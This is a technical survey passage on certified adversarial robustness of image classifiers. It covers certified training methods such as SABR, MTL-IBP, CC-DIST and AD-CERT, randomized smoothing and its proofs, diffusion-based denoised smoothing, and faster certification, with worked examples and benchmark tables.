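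In the one-input example with $\lambda=0.1$ and an attack that finds $x=0.5$, the box runs from 0.4 to 0.6. In this box, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most 0.6 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is at least 0, so the lower bound on the margin is 0. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1 than the bound of −0.4 for the whole ball, and the loss is 0.693 instead of 0.913. De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10 used $\lambda=0.01$ at a radius of 2/255 and $\lambda=0.7$ at 8/255. At the smaller radius, SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU by a constant factor.

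The size of the box also determines how strongly training constrains the weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* attributes the rise in tightness mainly to the size of the box propagated during training, not to the certified radius.

TAPS, from Yuhao Mao and colleagues in 2023, divides the network instead of the ball. Interval arithmetic on the first part gives a box of possible hidden values, and PGD searches this box for the values that give the highest loss in the second part. The box is too large because it includes combinations of hidden values that no image can produce, which can make the estimate of the worst-case loss too high. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the estimate and partly cancels the first error.

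With the ten rotating layers split this way, intervals through the first six are only 8 times too wide, and a successful attack on the last four adds no further error. TAPS runs a separate attack for every class to match the way verifiers work. STAPS combines the two methods by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted sum of the attack's loss and the IBP loss:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y).$$

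De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed it together with two close relatives. In the example, an attack that finds $x=0.5$ has a loss of 0.644 and the IBP loss is 0.913. With $\alpha=0.5$ the combined loss is

$$0.5\times0.644+0.5\times0.913=0.779,$$

and with $\alpha=0.01$ it is 0.647. One relative, CC-IBP, averages the score differences before computing the loss. Its margin for $\alpha=0.5$ is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times(-0.4)=-0.15$, which gives a loss of 0.771. The other, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses and gives 0.767.

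Even with a weight of 0.01, the IBP loss can contribute about as much to the total as the loss from the attack. In a deep network, the interval bound on a margin may be −50, which makes the IBP loss about 50 and its weighted contribution about 0.5.

The methods also differ in training time. If an ordinary training step takes one unit of time, a step of SABR or MTL-IBP takes $M+2$ units with an $M$-step attack. De Palma and Bunel's team used a one-step attack in most settings, which takes 3 units, and an eight-step attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which takes 10. TAPS takes about 46 units with eight attack steps and ten classes, if each part of the network accounts for half of the ordinary time.

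### Choosing the weight

De Palma et al. call a loss expressive if increasing a single parameter raises it continuously and monotonically from the attack's loss to the IBP loss. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP qualify, as does SABR with $\lambda$ as the parameter. They hypothesize that being able to cover the range between the two losses matters more than the exact formula.

The evidence mostly supports this. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ grew, while certified accuracy could rise and then fall. The best values of $\alpha$ for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 were between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and depends more on training. With careful tuning, all four losses performed similarly on the larger datasets.

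Good tuning explains only part of the improvement. In 2021 Fan and Li tested a loss equivalent to MTL-IBP with $\alpha=0.5$, as a baseline in a layer-by-layer training procedure. The baseline reached 26.22% certified accuracy under interval bounds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while MTL-IBP reached 34.61% with the same $\alpha$ and the same kind of bound. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the training procedure and to Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalty.

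De Palma and Bunel's team found evidence against many researchers' assumption that the best training loss would be the one closest to the true worst-case loss. They compared the two losses on held-out CIFAR-10 training images for several values of $\alpha$, approximating the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were not the ones with the most accurate training loss. Their training losses were too high at 2/255 and too low at 8/255. The branch-and-bound figures covered only 100 images.

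### An unsound loss and a sound certificate

None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the attack in the one-input example starts at $x=-0.5$ and gets stuck. With $\alpha=0.01$, the MTL-IBP loss is

$$0.99\times0.437+0.01\times0.913=0.442,$$

well below the true worst-case loss of 0.644. SABR fails in the same way. A box from −0.6 to −0.4 contains only points with a margin of 0.6, so its loss is 0.437. TAPS can also miss the worst point, because PGD examines only a few points in its box of hidden values.

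A low training loss does not prove that the network is robust on any given image. The certificates are still sound because a verifier computes them from the trained network.

Melis and colleagues describe the full procedure for AD-CERT, their training method. They discard misclassified images, attack the rest with AutoAttack, then try IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound with α,β-CROWN, stopping at the first method that succeeds. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, training took 7.4 hours on part of an A100 GPU. Certifying the 10,000 test images took about three days, or 26 seconds per image, compared with 10 hours in total at 8/255.

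Branch and bound finishes on these networks partly because few of their ReLUs are unstable. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable ReLUs on MNIST by sampling 50 points around each image. At a radius of 0.1, an IBP-trained network had a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Having fewer unstable ReLUs also makes the loss smoother, which helps explain why a one-step attack is often good enough during certified training.

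The same effect can help against attacks. De Palma and colleagues found that Exp-IBP could prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which one-step adversarial training collapses. They also found that pure IBP training beat adversarial training with ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10, when they used shallower networks and longer schedules. Both results concern empirical robustness, which is tested without a verifier.

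### Learning from a teacher that cannot be verified

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy and resist attacks better than certified ones, even though verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to match both the teacher's outputs and the correct labels. The student is the network to certify, and it has the same architecture as the teacher.

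CC-DIST, De Palma's method, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's $i$-th feature on the clean image, and $h_i$ the student's on the attacked image. The student's interval bounds for this feature are $l_i$ and $u_i$. CC-DIST moves both bounds towards $h_i$,

$$\hat l_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha l_i,\qquad \hat u_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha u_i,$$

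and adds a penalty for the end that is further from the teacher:

$$L_{\text{CC-DIST}}=L_{\text{CC-IBP}}+\beta\sum_i\max\big\{(\hat l_i-t_i)^2,\ (\hat u_i-t_i)^2\big\}.$$

The same $\alpha$ appears in both terms, and $\beta$ is 5 divided by the number of features. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's is 0.8, and the interval bounds are 0 and 3. With $\alpha=0.01$, the adjusted bounds are 0.792 and 0.822, and the larger squared distance from the teacher's feature is 0.043, so the penalty mostly depends on the attacked feature. With $\alpha=0.5$, the bounds are 0.4 and 1.9, and the larger squared distance is 0.81, so the penalty mostly pushes the student to tighten its intervals.

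For each setting, De Palma trained six networks with the teacher and six without it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results, so the benefit depends on the teacher's robustness.

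AD-CERT keeps the teacher away from the interval bounds. Write $p_T(x)$ for the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image and $p_S(x_{\text{adv}})$ for the student's on the attacked image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y).$$

This is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label in the attack term. Melis and colleagues prove that the term has the same gradient as adversarial training with those probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, which approaches zero only as the margin grows to infinity. The teacher's probabilities make the target margin finite. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the attack term is smallest when the student's scores for them on the attacked image differ by $\log 9$, about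 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, which is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate this effect.

They also compared the two methods with the same teachers, codebase and verifier. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
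| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% |

CC-DIST had higher clean accuracy, while AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy. The 5.4-point gap in certified accuracy at 2/255 probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, since De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-DIST in that setting. The comparison used AD-CERT's settings for both methods, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap. They say the main remaining difference from De Palma's set-up is the teacher. But at 8/255, trying four teachers changed CC-DIST's certified accuracy by only about one point, so it is still unclear what caused the much larger drop from De Palma's figure at 2/255.

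De Palma had also tried using a teacher's scores instead of its features and found that features worked better. The score version compared the teacher with a mixture of attacked scores and interval bounds, so this finding does not contradict AD-CERT's results. Each team found its own design better in its own set-up, and no independent comparison has settled which is better.

### Results for ReLU networks

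The next table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy for the seven-layer network. The first five rows come from Mao and colleagues. The TAPS row gives the results for TAPS or STAPS, whichever had the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
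| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At 2/255, mixing attacks with interval bounds improved accuracy substantially. SABR's clean accuracy was ten points higher than IBP's, and its certified accuracy was nearly eight points higher. Later methods are much closer together, with AD-CERT leading CC-DIST by 0.48 points, or 48 test images. De Palma also tunes on the test images, as is common in the field, and this can favour a method by a fraction of a point. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned earlier methods on equal terms, recent advances looked smaller than their original papers suggested.

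On TinyImageNet, CC-DIST reaches 43.78% clean accuracy, close to the 47.96% from ordinary training of the same network. The larger ImageNet64, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, remains much harder. CC-DIST averaged 28.62% clean accuracy there and 14.12% certified accuracy at 1/255.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed since IBP, and every ReLU method in the table except CROWN-IBP reaches between 35.2% and 35.9%. The newer methods mainly improve clean accuracy. Better verification could add little to AD-CERT's certified accuracy, because the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, less than one point higher. Its adversarially trained teacher has 41.99% accuracy under the same attack and 73.55% clean accuracy, twenty points above the student's. Most of the loss therefore comes from training the network to be verifiable. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks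 are fundamentally limited at this radius, since SortNet reaches 40.39% with distance-based neurons, but nobody has proved this.

MNIST has less room for improvement. At a radius of 0.1 the certified accuracies of these methods range from 98.2% to 98.5%, and at 0.3 from 93.6% to 94.0%. The methods mostly fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained with a different method for a radius of 0.3, and found 452 of the 10,000 test images that none of the six could certify. If the networks had failed independently, almost no images would have failed on all six.

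## Certifying by adding noise and voting

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and picks the class with the most votes. It uses only the network's outputs, so the network doesn't have to be simple enough for a verifier to analyse, as it does in certified training. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how far an attacker must move the image before the winning class can change. The theorem holds for any classifier, including networks far too large for a verifier.

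Let $f$ be the base classifier, which takes an image and returns a class. The noise $\eta$ adds to every pixel value an independent normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

Call the probability on the right the vote share of class $c$. If the winning class $A$ has vote share $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, then $g$ predicts $A$ for every perturbation with L2 length below

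$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. It is 0 at 50% and 2.33 at 99%, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%.

The formula stays valid if a lower bound replaces $p_A$ and an upper bound replaces $p_B$. The runner-up's probability is at most $1-p_A$, so a lower bound on $p_A$ is enough, and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ with that bound as $p_A$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a lower bound of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. A separate bound for the runner-up helps when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. If $A$ has 80% and the runner-up 10%, with the same $\sigma$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.53 and the one-bound formula gives 0.42.

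On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical L2 length of 27.7, about 24 times the radius of 1.16. An attacker's perturbation within that radius is small compared with the noise, so it can change only a limited number of votes.

### Why the radius holds

Take two classes and fix a perturbation $\delta$. The vote at $x+\delta$ uses noise centred on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. At any point $z$, the ratio of the new noise density to the old one is

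$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)-\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$.

In the worst case, the base classifier makes $A$ lose as many votes as possible when the image moves. It assigns $A$ a region of inputs that has probability $p_A$ under the old noise and is as improbable as possible under the new noise. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart, that region consists of the points where the ratio is lowest. Because the ratio depends only on $\delta\cdot(z-x)$, these points are everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

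For this worst base classifier, the vote share of $A$ at $x+\delta$ is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, $A$'s share of the votes in the worst case is 91% for a perturbation of length 0.5, 63% for length 1, and 50% for length 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same $p_A$ gives $A$ at least as large a share, so $A$ keeps its majority for any perturbation shorter than 1.16. With more than two classes, the runner-up's share is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ by the same argument, and this upper limit equals the lower limit on $A$'s share when $\|\delta\|_2=R$.

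No proof can get a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case classifier has exactly those shares and its prediction changes just beyond $R$. For linear classifiers with two classes, $R$ is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the input was 0.3 from the boundary. With $\sigma=0.3$, class 1 wins 84.1% of the votes, so the certified radius is $0.3\times\Phi^{-1}(0.841)\approx 0.3$. With other base classifiers, the smoothed classifier may be much more robust than the formula shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that predicts the same class everywhere, even though its certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily small.

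### The same theorem as a Lipschitz bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. Let $p_c(x)$ be the vote share of class $c$ at $x$. They proved that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. The lead of $A$ on this scale therefore shrinks at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the lead by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$. The radius is a margin divided by a constant, as in a Lipschitz-bounded network, but here the constant comes from averaging over noise rather than from constraints on the layers.

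To prove this, let $Z$ be standard normal noise and $u$ a direction of length 1. The slope of $p_c$ along $u$ is $1/\sigma$ times the average of $Z\cdot u$ over all noise draws, with draws that $f$ does not assign to $c$ counted as zero. If $f$ assigns a share $p$ of the draws to $c$, this average is largest when those draws fill the half-space where $Z\cdot u$ is highest. It then equals the normal density at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is one divided by that same density, so the densities cancel and the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ along $u$ is at most $1/\sigma$.

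Without the transformation, the certified radius would be much smaller. A raw vote share can change at a rate of up to $0.40/\sigma$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and vote shares of 99% and 1%, dividing the lead of 0.98 by twice that rate gives a radius of 0.61, compared with 1.16 with the transformation.

Two earlier groups proved smaller radii for the same smoothed classifier. PixelDP, by Lecuyer and colleagues, used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output can reveal about its input. Li and colleagues used Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Each proof summarizes the difference between the two noise distributions in one or two numbers, then bounds how much that difference could change any classifier's output. The Neyman–Pearson argument uses the distributions themselves, so its bound is exact. In the running example with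 $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.28 by Lecuyer's bound, 0.95 by Li's and 1.16 by the exact one.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certifier estimates them. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify $n$ = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes $k$ for the candidate.
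3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true vote share.
4. If the bound is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the share $p$ at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$. With the usual $\alpha=0.001$, the certifier issues a false certificate for a given image at most 0.1% of the time. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a bound of 0.99, and therefore the radius of 1.16.

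The second sample has to be fresh because the candidate was chosen for having the most votes in the first, perhaps partly by luck, so its count there is biased upwards. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because a wrong candidate's true share is at most one half, so the certifier almost always abstains.

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which for 100,000 votes is 0.99993. The radius is then $3.81\sigma$, and no image can get a larger one. The limit moves slowly with the number of votes:

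| Unanimous votes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest radius | 1.50σ | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ |

Reaching $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 votes, and $5\sigma$ about 24 million.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer votes. The classifier compares the two leading counts and abstains if the difference could be due to chance. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy with 12% abstentions, while 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. But the certificate applies to the ideal classifier $g$, not to this estimate of it. An attacker who moves an image almost to the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the deployed classifier may then abstain even though $g$ still gives the same answer.

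Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then give false certificates. Its simplest example has one input value and $\sigma=1$. Noisy values below −1 vote for class 0, those above 1 vote for class 1, and the rest are discarded. At $x=-0.1$, class 0 receives 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at $x=0$, only 0.1 away.

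The theorem applies to the probability that a noisy input falls in a fixed region. A class's share of the surviving copies also depends on how many survive, which changes as the image moves. Dividing by all the copies, including the discarded ones, corrects this. The shares in the example are then 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula that uses both classes gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found that labels changed inside the uncorrected radii of a released confidence filter. The uncorrected formula is safe when the filter keeps a convex region of inputs.

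### How much noise

The main choice in this method is the noise level $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues trained and certified a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 at four values of $\sigma$. The table gives certified accuracy by L2 radius, with clean accuracy in the first results column.

| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
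| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

For a given vote share, more noise gives a larger certified radius, but it also hides the object, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. The sudden zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. For $\sigma=0.25$ that limit is 0.95, so no image can have a certificate at radius 1.

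Larger images tolerate more noise. A $\sigma$ that makes a CIFAR-10 image unrecognisable leaves a 224 × 224 photograph recognisable. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a smoothed classifier for 112 × 112 images can shrink its noisy input to 56 × 56 and reuse the base classifier of a 56 × 56 smoothed classifier that has half the $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the classifier for larger images then certifies twice the radius.

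### Teaching the base classifier to cope with noise

An ordinary network classifies images with this much noise badly because it was not trained on them. Its certificates are still valid, but most are small or missing. The simplest remedy is noise augmentation, or training on noisy copies of the images with their true labels. Cohen and colleagues got the best results when the training noise matched the $\sigma$ used for certification, and too little training noise hurt results more than too much.

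Salman and colleagues added adversarial training with an attack aimed at the vote. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches the L2 ball for the image $x'$ that maximises

$$-\log\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big],$$

and then trains on noisy copies of that image. An earlier attack maximised the average loss, $\mathbb E_\eta[-\log F_y(x'+\eta)]$, which looks almost the same but works much less well.

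For example, suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies of each image. The network gives the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 on the copies of one image, and 0.4 on both copies of another. The average loss is 4.7 for the first image and 0.9 for the second, so the earlier attack selects the first, where the true class wins one of the two votes. SmoothAdv selects the second, where the true class has a lower average probability and loses both votes.

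SmoothAdv estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies during training. On CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Pre-training on ImageNet raised this to 62%, and 500,000 extra unlabelled images raised it to 63%. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of Cohen's networks under attack. Cohen's networks were therefore less robust, and a better certificate could not have closed the gap. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates because it defends the network's answer on a single image, not the vote.

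Other methods skip the slow attack. The consistency loss of Jeong and Shin (2020) penalises a network whose predictions differ between noisy copies of one image. MACER (2020) adds a differentiable estimate of the certified radius to the training objective and maximises it. On CIFAR-10 at radii 0.5 and 1, both came within about a percentage point of SmoothAdv or beat it slightly. Later work averages several networks so that the votes vary less. Horváth and colleagues published one such ensemble in 2022, and DRT (2021) also trains the networks to differ from each other.

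### Removing the noise first

The theorem allows any base classifier, including a chain of two models. In denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, a denoiser cleans the noisy copy and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The first denoisers were not very good. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove Gaussian noise. They used both the diffusion model and the classifier exactly as released.

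The only adjustment concerns scale. A diffusion model expects an input of the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ now has standard deviation 1 and the step $t$ sets how much noise there is. Multiplying a smoothing copy $x+\sigma\eta$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives this form if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of $\sigma=0.5$ on the standard scale from 0 to 1 becomes noise of $\sigma=1$ on the model's scale. The matching diffusion step has $\alpha_t=0.5$.

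To generate a picture, a diffusion model removes noise gradually over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues instead use its first estimate of the clean image, which takes one evaluation per noisy copy. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. The full process adds new noise at each step and fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. Compared with the first estimate, a sampler that adds no new noise raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet, a common CIFAR-10 classifier, on denoised images at $\sigma=1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 evaluations per noisy copy.

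Much of the advantage over the earlier denoisers comes from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at only one noise level, $\sigma=0.5$, and an ordinary classifier correctly classified 60.1% of the images that the diffusion model denoised at that level. Training on three levels raised this accuracy to 68.1%, and the standard training over the full range raised it to 72.3%.

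Denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier learned from. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%, without any data beyond CIFAR-10. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) extends this approach by training the classifier on the denoising errors that most degrade its predictions, and reports the best certified accuracy so far for smoothing with diffusion models.

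### Certified accuracy by radius

The first table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, as Carlini and colleagues compiled them. Each entry uses whichever noise level was best for that radius.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 22.0% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Noise augmentation | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistency loss | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
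| SmoothAdv | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| SmoothAdv, extra data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Ensemble (Horváth) | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| Earlier denoiser | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet results come from samples of the test images, such as 500 for noise augmentation and 1,000 for the diffusion denoiser.

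| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Consistency loss | 50.0% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| MACER | 57.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Ensemble (Horváth) | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| DRT | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Earlier denoiser | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
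| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Diffusion denoising is well ahead at small radii and also has much higher clean accuracy, 82.8% on ImageNet at the lowest noise level. Some of this lead comes from scale and data. The ImageNet system combines a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, while noise augmentation used a ResNet-50. The CIFAR-10 classifier was pretrained on a much larger dataset. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet was not, so it is the fairer comparison, and its certified accuracy of 63.8% at radius 0.5 is still higher than that of every other method without extra data.

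At large radii the ranking reverses, and networks trained from the start to give consistent predictions under heavy noise do better than a denoiser followed by a classifier. Under such noise, the denoiser tends to add features of another class, which the classifier then detects.

More recent gains come mainly from adapting the noise to the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports improvements in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods that adapt the noise, of 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These are relative gains, so a 15.6% improvement would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 58%, not 66%.

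### A different σ for each image

The best entries at different radii usually belong to different classifiers. On ImageNet, the diffusion system with $\sigma=0.25$ certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1. With $\sigma=1$, it certifies 29.5% at radius 2 but only 50.0% at radius 0.5. An operator has to pick one noise level, but Sun and colleagues found that the level giving the largest radius varies widely across CIFAR-10 test images, so any single choice is suboptimal for many of them.

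Choosing the best $\sigma$ for each image invalidates the proof. The theorem compares the votes at $x$ and $x+\delta$ under the same noise, but the attacked image might receive a different $\sigma$. For example, in one dimension, let the base classifier answer $B$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $A$ everywhere else. At $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$, class $A$ gets 93% of the votes, which gives a radius of 1.47. If the rule for choosing $\sigma$ assigns $\sigma=0.1$ to the input 0.5, then $B$ gets 68% of the votes there, so the prediction changes well inside the certified ball.

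The proof holds if $\sigma$ is constant in some ball around $x$. Inside that ball, the classifier is identical to one with a fixed $\sigma$, so the usual theorem applies, and the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and $R$. Some earlier methods kept $\sigma$ constant by storing a region and a $\sigma$ for each test image already processed. The answer for an image could then depend on which images came before it, and the system could not process images in parallel.

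Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level $\sigma$. Its classes are the candidate values of $\sigma$, and its own noise level is fixed and at least as high as the largest candidate. Smoothing certifies that its choice is constant within some radius $R_\sigma$. The main classifier then votes with the chosen $\sigma$, which gives a radius $R_c$, and the final certified radius is the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$. To train the second classifier, they label each training image with the $\sigma$ that gives it the largest radius, estimated from 100 noisy copies.

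Either vote can give a wrong result by chance, so each gets half of the permitted error rate $\alpha$. Halving $\alpha$ lowers the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.79\sigma$. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation at test time. A more serious limitation is that the noise chooser must also be robust. If a small perturbation can change its choice, the certified radius is small even when the main classifier would have supported a large one.

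### Thousands of passes per image

Certification is slow. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. The diffusion system processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes about two weeks.

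The easiest way to reduce computation is to use fewer votes and accept smaller radii. Using 1,000 votes instead of 100,000 reduces the largest possible radius by about a third, but for an image with 99.1% of the votes at $\sigma=0.5$, the radius falls only from 1.16 to about 1.00. Other researchers stop sampling once an image's result is clear, or use confidence bounds that remain valid when sampling stops early. All of these methods count real votes, so the guarantee is unaffected.

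*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the voting with a calculation. Laplace-bridged smoothing (LBS) runs the network once and approximates all but its last layer by a linear function around the image. Gaussian noise passed through a linear function stays Gaussian, which gives an approximate distribution for the scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. LBS then draws samples from this distribution, counts how often class $A$ has the highest probability, and uses a lower confidence bound on that fraction in the usual radius formula.

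The samples are lists of ten or a thousand numbers, so drawing them is very fast. Lin and colleagues report that certification is nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, which cannot run many copies in parallel. LBS also certified more images than standard smoothing and did not need a network trained on noise.

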